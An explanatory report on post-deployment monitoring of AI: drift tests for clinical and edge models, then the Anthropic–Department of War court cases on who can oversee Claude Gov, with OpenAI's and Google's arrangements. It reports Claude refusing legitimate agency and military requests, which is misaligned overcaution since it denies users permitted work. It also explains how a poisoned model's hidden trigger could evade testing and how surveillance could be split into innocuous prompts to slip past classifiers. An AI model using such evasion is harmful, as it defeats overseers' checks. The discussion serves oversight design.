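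Hao and colleagues tested the adaptation method on animal photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, plus clean ones. Models adapted to each cause separately averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 42.4% for a single model adapted to all the images and 38.7% for the original model. The researchers assumed that the cause of each distortion was already known. Choosing the wrong cause would sharply reduce accuracy. A model adapted to fog scored 66.7% on foggy images, but 16.4% on other distortions and 26.8% on clean images.

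They also tested the whole system on two data sets, one with 27,604 images of objects photographed from cars in European cities and the other with images of 201 kinds of animal. They used historical weather records to decide which images in both sets would get artificial rain, snow or fog. On the city images, Nazar's average accuracy was 10.1% to 19.4% higher than that of a single model adapted to everything. In a separate test with eight combinations of weather, the software identified the causes perfectly in seven.

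The test made the causes easy to find, because every image from a rainy day got artificial rain and every log entry included the weather. In real use, the log may not record the cause of a fault. Hao and colleagues give the example of bad camera lenses from one manufacturer. If the log didn't name the lens maker, the software could trace the fault only to a phone model or a location. Nazar also lost its advantage in a test where each location had mostly a few kinds of animal and the distortion was moderate. A clinic that sees a narrow range of patients might have the same problem.

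Automatic repair can correct for drift, but it makes oversight harder. In its default mode, which Hao and colleagues call "autopilot", Nazar installs new models without human approval, so the hashes on the phones no longer match any approved version. The detector flags fewer images after adaptation, but this isn't independent evidence that the repair worked, because adaptation trains the model to be confident and the detector measures only confidence. Accuracy did improve in the experiments, but Hao and colleagues knew this only because their test images had correct labels. An operator that needs an approved baseline should use the manual mode, in which staff receive an alert and decide whether to adapt, and should run each new version on a fixed test set before installing it.

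### What EdgeSync and continual learning changed

Nazar took an average of 49.5 minutes to produce new models, including only 46 seconds to search for causes. *EdgeSync* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster system for cameras with a continuous connection. A small model analyses the video near the camera and uploads selected frames, which a larger model in the cloud labels. The cloud then retrains the last layers of the small model and sends back only the parts that changed.

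The system ranks frames by how uncertain the small model was about them and how recent they are, then uploads the top 70%. In tests with only 20% of the frames, accuracy fell because there was too little training data. The published formula for recency is worth checking before reusing the method because, read literally, it gives older frames the higher score, while the paper's text describes the opposite.

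Dong and colleagues tested EdgeSync on about seven hours of YouTube video with changing light, weather and speed:

| System | Accuracy | Time per update | Upload | Download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 62.40% | None | None | None |
| Ekya, an earlier system | 68.70% | 103 seconds | 255 kbps | 358 kbps |
| EdgeSync | 72.09% | 21 seconds | 178 kbps | 1,836 kbps |

EdgeSync uploads less than Ekya but downloads about five times as much, because it updates the model more often. For a device with an intermittent connection, faster updates matter less than the connection. If the clinic's link stays open for ten minutes, an update that takes 21 seconds can reach the device in the same session, while one that takes 49.5 minutes has to wait two weeks.

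The accuracy figures measure how often the small model agreed with the large one, so the small model would score higher if it learned to copy the large one's mistakes. A reviewer needs some labels from people to check whether the answers are right.

In *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (Davalas, Michail and colleagues, 2026), the device stores doubtful images and later sends them to the cloud, where a human expert labels them. The cloud retrains the model on these images and some of the original training data, then returns it to the device. This design suits an intermittent link better because the device can hold the images until it has a connection.

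Davalas and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the images. ODIN picks those on which the model has low confidence, after a small adjustment to the image that makes unfamiliar inputs easier to recognise. ECDD watches for disagreements between the model and its user. It records 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, and keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent readings:

Zₜ = (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁ + λXₜ

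Xₜ is the latest 0 or 1, and λ sets how quickly older values lose weight in the average. An alarm sounds when Zₜ rises too far above the long-run rate of disagreement. At the clinic, a health worker who often overrode the software would trigger it, provided the log recorded the overrides.

The study measured accuracy separately on images like the original training data and on images like those the device met in use. For traffic signs, the original model scored 95.3% on the familiar images and 71.3% on the new ones. A clinic that relied only on a fixed test set could make the same mistake and see an excellent score while the device struggled with its actual patients. Davalas and colleagues then compared the selection methods, using the same retraining procedure for each. These are the average accuracies on the new images:

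| Data set | Before updates | Random images | ODIN | ECDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 71.3% | 70.4% | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Malaria in blood cells | 90.3% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Diseased leaves | 78.7% | 89.7% | 91.5% | 91.7% |

No method was best throughout, and choosing images at random worked best for malaria. On the traffic signs, updating with ECDD made the model less accurate. The simulated driver was right 95% of the time, so some of the disagreements came from the driver's mistakes. Retraining only on new images was even worse. The model lost some of what it had learned, and its accuracy on familiar signs fell from 95.3% to an average of 81.2%. A reviewer should therefore test every update on both new and familiar images before approving it.

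### A change halfway through the fortnight

Suppose the clinic's approved baseline flags 10% of readings. In the first week after an upload, the device makes 280 readings and flags 28, as expected. In the second week, after something changes, it flags 42 of 280, or 15%. The reviewer receives all 560 records at once.

The simplest test compares the number of flags in the batch with the number expected:

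z = (observed − expected) / √(np(1 − p))

Here n is the number of readings and p is the baseline rate. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance. Over the fortnight, the device flagged 70 readings, when 56 were expected. The standard deviation is √(560 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 7.1, so z is about 1.97. This is just above the usual limit of 1.96. Chance alone puts z further from zero than that limit, in one direction or the other, about one time in 20. A reviewer who checks 26 uploads a year would therefore expect about one such result a year from a healthy device, and could reasonably ignore this one.

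In the second week alone, there were 42 flags against an expected 28. The standard deviation is about 5.0, so z is about 2.79, and chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 tries. The excess is 14 flags whether or not the first week is included, but including it adds random variation, which hides the change.

Many monitoring tools use another measure, the population stability index (PSI). It adds up the differences between the current share aᵢ and the expected share eᵢ in each category:

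PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

For the second week, with flagged and unflagged readings as the two categories, this gives

(0.15 − 0.10) ln(0.15 / 0.10) + (0.85 − 0.90) ln(0.85 / 0.90) ≈ 0.023

The usual alarm threshold is 0.1, so the index would not raise an alarm even if the reviewer looked only at the bad week. The flag rate would have to reach about 21%, more than double the baseline, to trigger one. The index also does not account for the number of readings. A rise from 10% to 15% gives 0.023 with either 280 readings or 280,000, although the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance in the larger sample.

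To separate the readings by week, the reviewer needs to know when the device made each one. If the server keeps only the upload time, all 560 readings appear to come from the same moment, and the reviewer can run only the pooled test. These times also help to find the cause, because the reviewer can ask the clinic what happened on day 8.

The calculation assumes that the 10% baseline is exact. If the baseline came from a single earlier fortnight of 560 readings, its own uncertainty would reduce z to about 1.3 for the pooled batch and 2.1 for the second week. The operator should therefore base it on several thousand readings if it can.

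### Looking for the split afterwards

The reviewer doesn't know in advance that the change came on day 8. A reviewer who tests every possible starting day and reports the most striking result will often find a "change" in ordinary data, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. A 14-day batch can be split between days in 13 places, so the limit for each test falls from 0.05 to about 0.004. The second week's result has a p-value of about 0.005, just above that limit. The correction is too strict here, since the 13 tests share most of their data, but it shows that the evidence is weaker than z = 2.79 suggests.

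A better choice is a test designed to run day by day, such as the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), a feasibility study of monitoring for clinical AI, notes that researchers have already used CUSUM charts to follow the performance of AI systems over time. For the clinic, the rule could be

S = max(0, S_yesterday + flags today − 5)

The baseline is 4 flags a day and the rate that worries the reviewer is 6, so the rule subtracts 5, the midpoint, from each day's count. At the normal rate, S usually stays near zero. If the flags in the second week arrive evenly, at 6 a day, S rises by 1 each day and reaches 7 on day 14. An alarm level of 7 would therefore catch the change in this upload.

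The operator has to set the alarm level before looking at the data. With a level of 7, random variation at the normal rate would cause a false alarm roughly once every five months. A higher level would mean fewer false alarms but slower detection. The total, S, carries over from one upload to the next, so if it stood at 5 when the link closed, a weak signal could keep adding to it instead of starting again from zero.

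The device can do this calculation itself, because it only has to store one number. More elaborate checks also fit on very small devices. In *A Sequential Concept Drift Detection Method for On-Device Learning* (Yamada and Matsutani, 2023), the device tracks how far the average of recent inputs has moved from that of the training data. The method ran on a Raspberry Pi Pico with 264 kB of memory. Compared with methods that store whole batches, it used 88.9% to 96.4% less memory and was 3.8% to 4.3% less accurate. An on-screen warning could reach the clinic's staff days before the log reaches a reviewer.

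### Why one central baseline can mislead

Studies of tuberculosis software suggest that a company supplying X-ray software to hundreds of clinics would get poor results if it gave them all the same threshold and the same expected flag rate.

Scores change between versions of the same product. Codlin and colleagues found that the median score for the same 2,708 people rose from 0.35 with the older Lunit version to 0.61 with the newer one. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) compared versions 6 and 7 of CAD4TB on 12,890 X-rays from Dhaka. The median score fell from 53.0 to 9.6 for people without tuberculosis and rose from 81.0 to 97.2 for people with the disease. The newer version was clearly better at telling the two groups apart, but a monitor that compared its scores with the old baseline would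 still flag a large change.

The threshold needed to catch 90% of tuberculosis cases fell from 62 to 50 for CAD4TB, but only from 61 to 60 for qXR, another product in the same study. A programme therefore can't apply a general rule such as "raise the threshold after every update". It has to run both versions on the same images and compare the results. These products also change often. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that new versions of all three products behind the World Health Organization's 2021 recommendation had since been released.

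Site effects are harder to notice because the software and its hashes stay the same. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 products on 774 people in South Africa, of whom 258 had tuberculosis. CAD4TB version 7 needed a threshold of 3 to catch about 90% of them. At a threshold of 50, which an earlier evaluation had given for the same version, it caught only 64.0% and would have missed about 93 people instead of 26.

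The South African threshold would have been just as unsuitable in Dhaka. The clinic there would have sent more than half of the people without tuberculosis for sputum tests, because they scored above 3.

Differences between the two studies help to explain the gap. Everyone in the Dhaka sample had symptoms, compared with about half of the South African sample, and the South African study used a broader definition of a confirmed case. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (2021) found that the type of X-ray machine also affected the performance of some products. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (2025) found that, even within one region, versions 6 and 7 needed very different thresholds in South Africa and Lesotho.

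The operator should therefore keep a separate baseline for each combination of site, X-ray machine and software version. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), the World Health Organization advises programmes to set thresholds locally with real data. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mobile screening project in Manila did this with modest resources. Radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people for sputum tests. Staff ran the X-rays of all 641 through CAD4TB and found that the 224th highest score was 27.03. They chose a slightly lower threshold of 25 to miss fewer cases.

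After two weeks, the software had referred 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%, but the laboratory could handle at most 35%. The team raised the threshold to 28. With only 88 people, the true referral rate could have been from about 27% to 48%, so this was weak evidence that the threshold was wrong. The change was still sensible because the laboratory had a fixed capacity and the team kept watching the rate. Over the next eight months, the rate settled at 32.6% of 7,994 people, a far better baseline than the first two weeks.

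### The patients nobody tested

The clinic can't use statistics on flags to work out how many cases the software misses. It would also need correct diagnoses for the people the software didn't flag, and they usually go home without a sputum test.

*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an estimate of sensitivity can depend on people who were never tested. In Uganda, the team screened 52,835 people with qXR and didn't request sputum from the 83.1% who scored below 0.1. Nothing in the screening log could show how many of them would have tested positive. Assuming 0.1% would have, the software caught 79.1% of cases at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, but assuming 0.3%, it caught only 65.6%.

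The clinic can't easily settle this for itself. About 504 of its patients go unflagged each fortnight. If 0.1% of them had tuberculosis, there would be about one missed case every four weeks, and at 0.3% there would be about three. Telling these rates apart reliably would take something like a year of testing every unflagged patient, or about 13,000 extra sputum tests. A network of clinics could share the work by testing a small random sample of unflagged patients at each site and pooling the results.

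The flagged patients do get tests. If the share of them with confirmed tuberculosis falls sharply while the number of flags rises, the software is probably flagging too many healthy people. But in Uganda only 5.3% of valid sputum results were positive. At that rate, the clinic's 56 flagged patients per fortnight would include about three cases. A drop from three to one could easily be chance, so the reviewer would have to combine several months of results.

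### False alarms across many devices

A drift test that works for one clinic can overwhelm a reviewer who is responsible for a hundred. If 100 clinics with no drift each upload once a fortnight, and each upload has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the reviewer will get about five false alarms a fortnight. Someone has to investigate each one, perhaps by phoning a busy nurse, and the reviewer may soon start to ignore them.

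Applying the Bonferroni correction to 100 clinics raises the limit for z from 1.96 to about 3.48. Qin and colleagues made the same kind of correction when they compared 12 products in South Africa, lowering their limit for statistical significance from 0.05 to 0.0042. For the clinics, the correction would almost eliminate false alarms, but the real change in the example, with a z of 2.79, would no longer trigger an alarm.

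Nazar's approach can get round this problem. If 20 clinics install the same update and each flags 42 readings instead of 28 in the following week, the reviewer can add the counts together. The combined excess is 280 flags and z rises to about 12.5, so a change too small to prove at any one clinic is clear across the group. This only works if the log records the details that clinics might share, such as the software version, the X-ray machine and its maker. Grouping doesn't help with a fault at a single site, such as a damaged detector, so the reviewer still needs a separate test with a strict limit for each clinic.

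### Which records to upload

The reviewer can do most of these tests without any images, and the log entries are small enough for the clinic to send every one. Each entry should include the score as well as the flag, because a reviewer can't tell from yes-or-no results alone whether the median score has moved or what a different threshold would have done.

Images are large, so the device has to choose which to upload, and the best choice depends on how they will be used. For retraining, the images the software is least sure about are often the most useful, as EdgeSync assumes. They are a poor basis for estimating accuracy, because the software does worse on them than on others. If the clinic uploaded only the 20 X-rays the software was least sure about, and an expert found that it had misread ten of them, the reviewer could not conclude that half of all readings were wrong.

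To let the reviewer estimate accuracy, the device needs to pick images at random and record that it did so. Nazar's default of 1% would give the clinic about six images a fortnight, which is too few. A 10% sample would be 56 images, or 0.6 to 1.7 GB. If the link can't carry that much, the device could send fewer each time and the reviewer could combine several uploads. The randomly picked images should be labelled differently from the others so that nobody mixes them up later.

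### When the change is harmless

A real change in the flag rate may have a harmless cause. In Manila, the team raised the threshold again, from 28 to 32, after consulting staff. Carnimeo and colleagues report that the referral rate then fell from 32.6% to 24.7%. A test of the difference gives a z of about 10, and a reviewer who didn't know about the new threshold might suspect a serious fault. The population stability index is about 0.03, so a monitor based on it would not have detected the change.

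The new threshold reduced the laboratory's workload, but the share of screened people with a positive test also fell, from 4.9% to 4.2%. The threshold and differences between the people screened may both have contributed to the fall. *Beyond overall accuracy* (2026) reports a similar trade-off from another Philippine project, which used qXR. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 would have increased the share of sputum tests saved from an estimated 24.9% to 41.9%, but it would also have increased the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. A properly approved settings change can still harm patients, so the log should also record the evidence behind the approval.

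The mix of patients can also change while the device stays the same. In Uganda, Sung and colleagues found that 26.0% of people aged 40 and over scored at least 0.1, compared with 9.0% of younger people. Tuberculosis was about equally common in both groups, but the older people probably had more scars and other lung conditions. If the invented clinic saw the same pattern, its flag rate would be 10% when about 6% of its patients were 40 or over, and 15% when about 35% were. An outreach day for older residents could therefore produce the whole rise in the example.

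The reviewer can test this explanation by comparing each age group with its own baseline. If the device still flags 9% of the younger patients and 26% of the older ones, it is probably behaving as before. If the rate has risen within both groups, the reviewer should check the hashes, rerun some stored images and ask the clinic about its X-ray machine. The comparison requires each reading's record to include the patient's age, or at least an age band, so the operator has to decide to log it before the device leaves.

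## When records never reach the developer: language models on classified military networks

The clinic's drift tests work only if somebody receives the log. On a classified military network, the review gap can be short for the operator, but the company that built the model never sees the records. Public court papers from Anthropic's lawsuits against the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, describe such an arrangement in detail. The dispute was partly about what Anthropic could still see and change after it had handed over its Claude models.

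### What Anthropic could see

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Department started using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security users, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided Anthropic's case against the Department without a trial, on largely undisputed facts. Her order describes who could see what.

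The commercial version of Claude has three kinds of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the real-time safeguard only records risk scores for users' prompts. It can't block a request or affect what the model does. Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and it can't alter a model or shut it down after deployment.

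The usage policy for the Department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin describes the policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. If a military unit had broken the policy, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a person.

In early 2026, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic had no log it could check to see what Claude had done. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive,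 Dario Amodei, told the Department that the company had no objection to the use.

An earlier problem with a civilian agency was easier to fix. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. If Claude Gov also refused legitimate requests, Anthropic could start correcting the problem only after the Department or a contractor reported the refusals.

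This account is fairly reliable, although most of it comes from sworn statements by Anthropic's own staff and the company had an interest in showing that it couldn't interfere. The Department ran the systems, so it could check these claims, and it had strong reason to contradict them. It offered no evidence that Anthropic had access that would let it interfere.

Before using each new model, the Department's staff and outside cloud providers also test it with prompts that mimic real applications, and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic only responds to feedback and requests, and doesn't perform or supervise the evaluation. The approved baseline therefore belongs to the operator, and the developer may know that a model passed but not how it later behaved in service.

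### The dispute over drift

The Department based its case on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that Claude could drift, or "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic.

Lin found that the Department had no evidence for either danger in a model already in use. The weights of a deployed Claude model, which are the numbers it learned in training, stay the same, and Anthropic can't feed it new data from outside. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Department then tests and decides whether to install.

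The Department's argument changed during the case. On 17 March 2026, Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. The Department's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the threat was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly build unwanted behaviour into a future version. Lin treated this change as one sign that the Department had acted for other reasons.

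The later fear is more serious than the original one, because fixed weights are no protection against it. A poisoned model could behave normally until it met a particular phrase, place name or date. If this trigger appears in a share *f* of ordinary prompts, the chance that a test of *n* randomly chosen prompts includes it at least once is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a trigger appears once in a million prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. A saboteur could also choose a trigger that testers would never think to type. Testing against a baseline is therefore a good way to find a general decline in quality, but it often misses deliberately hidden behaviour.

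Lin answered that the Department had not shown that its tests would miss such a flaw, and that the Department controlled when any future model went into use. The Department had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. This is a good argument against singling out Anthropic, but it doesn't establish that the tests would catch a poisoned model from any supplier. If they wouldn't, records of real use are one of the few remaining ways to notice the flaw.

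### How a fixed model can change in use

"Static" describes the weights. A language model's answer also depends on everything it receives along with the user's request, including standing instructions, retrieved documents and the results of any tools. Suppose that *e(c)* is the model's error rate on tasks of type *c*, and *q(c)* is the share of such tasks in its current workload. Its overall error rate is

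E = Σ q(c) × e(c)

Fixed weights can hold each *e(c)* steady if the instructions and tools also stay the same. They do nothing to hold *q(c)* steady.

A hypothetical translation assistant makes serious errors in 2% of formal documents and 10% of intercepted messages full of slang. When the operator approves it, formal documents make up 90% of its work and intercepts 10%, so the overall error rate is 2.8%. When a crisis raises the share of intercepts to 60%, the error rate rises to 6.8%, even though the model file's hash is unchanged.

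Tools can also change the result. If staff connect the assistant to a new database in which many people share a name, it may start attaching messages to the wrong person. If they let it send reports without approval, its error rate may stay the same, but a mistake an analyst would have caught now reaches a commander. Lin's order notes that the risks of language models increase when they act with little or no human supervision.

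Changes in how people use the model are the hardest to detect. Analysts who once read every source document may come to trust the summaries and stop checking, yet the prompts and answers in the log could look the same. To detect this, a reviewer would need a record of what people did with each answer, such as the Vietnamese MedLog pilot's record of handled and ignored alerts.

The operator's staff make most of these changes, and only the operator can see them all. An audit log for such a system should therefore include the version of the standing instructions, the list of available tools, and identifiers for the documents the model retrieved, as well as the model's hash. Michael's memorandum was about changes that a supplier might make. If the Department guarded only against those, it would miss drift caused by its own changes.

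The pre-deployment tests are limited in the same way, because their prompts resemble the work the Department expects when it approves the model. If a unit finds a new use six months later, the baseline has no result for it, so the operator should test that use before relying on it.

### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

On 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, OpenAI reached an agreement to supply models for the Department's classified work. OpenAI says the agreement is stricter than Anthropic's, largely because OpenAI would keep a technical role after deployment.

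OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The models run only in the cloud, not on edge devices. OpenAI keeps full discretion over the safety software around them, including classifiers, which sort text into categories such as permitted and prohibited. The company says running and updating these classifiers will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

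If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI has much of the oversight that Anthropic lacked, since Anthropic couldn't read the scores from its own safeguard. OpenAI can change its classifiers when they miss something, and its staff can work inside the classified environment and learn from the records there.

Hosting a model in the cloud does not necessarily let its developer see how it is used, because a classified data centre can be completely cut off from the public internet. Claude Gov also reached the Department through partner platforms, and Anthropic saw none of its use. OpenAI's visibility comes from its right to run the classifiers and from its cleared staff. OpenAI doesn't specify whether those staff can read individual prompts, whether the classifiers can block a request, or whether any results reach the rest of the company.

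OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would require a model on an edge device, so a cloud-only contract rules them out. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but weaker for a weapon with a working data link. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an appeals court ruling in the wider dispute, describes how an AI system might identify a target, determine that the conditions for an attack are met, and launch a strike. A model in a data centre could do the first two steps and send the result to a weapon that launches the strike. The ban on edge devices makes such a weapon less practical, but the rest of the protection has to come from the contract and the classifiers.

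The contract's ban on directing autonomous weapons is narrower than the one on OpenAI's own list. OpenAI rules out any use of its technology for this purpose. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and forbids the system to direct such weapons independently only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. A classifier may be able to recognise that a prompt is about selecting targets, but it can't tell from the prompt whether the policy requires a person to approve the strike, or whether anyone has approved it.

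Surveillance raises a similar difficulty. On 2 March 2026 OpenAI and the Department added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. Someone building files on thousands of people could send each record separately with a harmless request to summarise it, so no single prompt would look like mass surveillance. A reviewer would have to examine the whole log for patterns, find out whether the people were Americans, and ask why the unit wanted the information. The classifiers help pick out suspicious requests, but verifying that OpenAI's limits are followed also takes people with access to the log and to the facts around it.

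OpenAI points out that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but it would first have to discover the breach. The company has a better safeguard against changes in the law. It says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits on its models.

Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal message that later appeared in the press. He was criticising a competitor hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with his company, so his opinion isn't independent evidence, and neither is OpenAI's favourable account of its own contract. Figures on how many requests the classifiers flagged, and what happened to those requests, would be much better evidence.

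### Google's employees and the air gap

Google made its own agreement with the Department in April 2026. In a letter, Google employees argued that nobody can monitor how a model is used on an air-gapped network.

Their best argument is that a supplier can't enforce a contract on a network it can't reach. If the customer uses the model in a way the contract forbids, the supplier doesn't find out, so it can't object, end the contract or warn anyone. A customer who knows this has little reason to fear the consequences. On this view, the supplier's only real decision comes before delivery, and it should not supply the model if it considers a use unacceptable and can't detect it.

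A developer that hands over a model and keeps no one inside the classified network cannot monitor it there. People inside the network can still read the model's logs, and they could include cleared employees of the developer. Whether anyone monitors the system depends on who has access and the authority to act, which the parties can settle in a contract.

Using cleared staff only partly addresses the employees' concern. Secrecy rules could prevent someone who finds a breach from describing it to colleagues, so the company's managers might have to decide, without knowing the facts, whether to continue the work. An employee who depends on the customer for access may also hesitate to complain. A contract could reduce these problems by naming a cleared official outside the operating unit to whom the developer's staff may report breaches.

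### The case against a supplier's veto

The Department says it has to decide how to use its own tools. The strongest form of this argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary or cut off money, but Anthropic's managers are unelected and don't answer to the public for the outcome of a war.

There is also a practical argument. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a vendor who can withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. A commander planning an operation needs to know that the software will work. According to MeriTalk, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Department, "not a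 tech company".

Michael said that Anthropic's leaders proposed in December 2025 that the Department call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. In combat, the delay from calling a supplier could lead to deaths. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Even so, a rule that allows exceptions only with the supplier's permission can amount to a veto when time is short.

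Giving the supplier access to the records would also carry a risk, because prompts from a military planning staff could reveal targets, sources and gaps in knowledge. Each company that holds the records gives foreign intelligence services another place to attack. The Department already employs cleared lawyers, testers and inspectors who could review the same records without this exposure.

Anthropic's best argument starts from its knowledge of the model. In an email to Michael, Amodei wrote that the company's proposed limits came from understanding its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations. The company didn't consider Claude reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also knew it wouldn't be able to watch the model at work or stop it after a mistake. A developer that can't rely on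 finding problems later has few options other than to set limits beforehand.

The public dispute often failed to distinguish a supplier's power to veto operations from its access to records, though a contract can grant one without the other. A supplier could read a sample of old records through cleared staff and learn about failures without being able to prevent an operation. The Department's argument against a veto is strong, particularly in combat. Its argument against this kind of access is weaker, because a delay of some months and a restricted group of readers would remove most of the operational danger.

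The Department could reply that knowledge also gives a supplier leverage. The executive's question about the overseas operation gave Michael what he called "material doubts" about whether Anthropic might disable its software, although the company could not stop the deployed model. A supplier that regularly read the records could ask such questions more often. It might train the next model differently or refuse to renew the contract. Whether this is a drawback depends on how much one trusts the Department to find its own mistakes.

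### Two rulings under two laws

The government had excluded Anthropic under two statutes, and two federal courts reviewed the exclusions separately. The courts reached opposite results partly because the statutes define a supply chain risk differently.

The law in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Michael had argued in a memorandum that restrictive contract terms would give Anthropic an "operational veto" and so met this definition. Lin disagreed, holding that the law covers hidden sabotage, not open insistence on contract terms. On 27 August 2026 she set aside the exclusion, along with much of the wider ban on Anthropic's products. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements. The ruling left the Department free to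 choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit reviewed an exclusion under a 2018 law that defines the risk more broadly. The law covers the risk that anyone, adversary or not, could interfere with how a product is built or run and so stop it from working as it should. On 25 September 2026, the court upheld the exclusion two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. The majority held that a supplier's good intentions made no difference.

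The two courts also looked at Anthropic's control over different periods. Lin emphasised that the company couldn't access or change a model once it was in use. Responding to a similar argument, the D.C. Circuit said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. Both descriptions are accurate, because a developer can have no access to a model throughout its service and still have great influence over its replacement.

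The baseline therefore needs the most attention from a reviewer when the model version changes. The operator could run the same few thousand prompts through the old and new models and compare their refusal rates. If the refusal rate for lawful military requests rose from 1% to 6%, the operator would have evidence of the kind of restriction that worried the majority, and could decline to install the new model. Comparing logs from before and after an installation would be less conclusive, because users' requests may also have changed.

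Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as requiring deliberate subversion or deceit, and thought Congress had not meant it to cover a contractor openly enforcing limits on how its product is used. She also warned that the next supplier would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being treated as a national security threat. If she is right, the ruling affects oversight by every developer, because a company could fear being excluded for requesting monitoring rights.

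Neither dispute is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the litigation database Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force for now.

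In the California case, Lin's final order took effect after she refused a one-week suspension. The government had already appealed her temporary order from March, and that appeal was still open in October, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Anthropic has therefore won against one exclusion but remains subject to the other.

### What the developer loses and the operator keeps

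None of these rulings settles who should read the logs. On the facts in Lin's order, the arrangement for Claude Gov divided the work of oversight like this:

| | Anthropic | Department of War |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Cannot see them | Can log and read them on its own systems |
| Risk scores | Cannot see them | Reviewers, if any, not publicly identified |
| Tests before use | Responds to feedback | Runs them with cloud providers |
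| Stopping a deployed model | Cannot | Can withdraw it from use |
| Changing the weights | Only by training a new model | Decides whether to install the new model |

Without these records, Anthropic loses information it would normally use to improve the model. If Claude Gov misread a certain type of map, the company might repeat the fault in the next version and in its civilian products. It also can't compare the Department's records with those of other customers to find problems that show up only faintly in each set, as a network of clinics could.

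If the Department finds a fault, it can change the standing instructions, disconnect a tool, restrict the model to certain users or stop using it altogether, without waiting for new weights. For these measures, the correction delay could be minutes. Only a fault in the weights needs a new model, which takes months to train and test.

The Department may find some faults hard to diagnose, though, because its staff can see that an answer was wrong but know less than Anthropic about how the model was trained. Risk scores present a similar problem. The operator may not know what a score of 0.7 means or how often it is a false alarm, and the developer, which knows how the scoring software is supposed to work, can't see the results. A small set of declassified or invented examples, sent back to the developer with their scores, would help both sides without exposing real operations.

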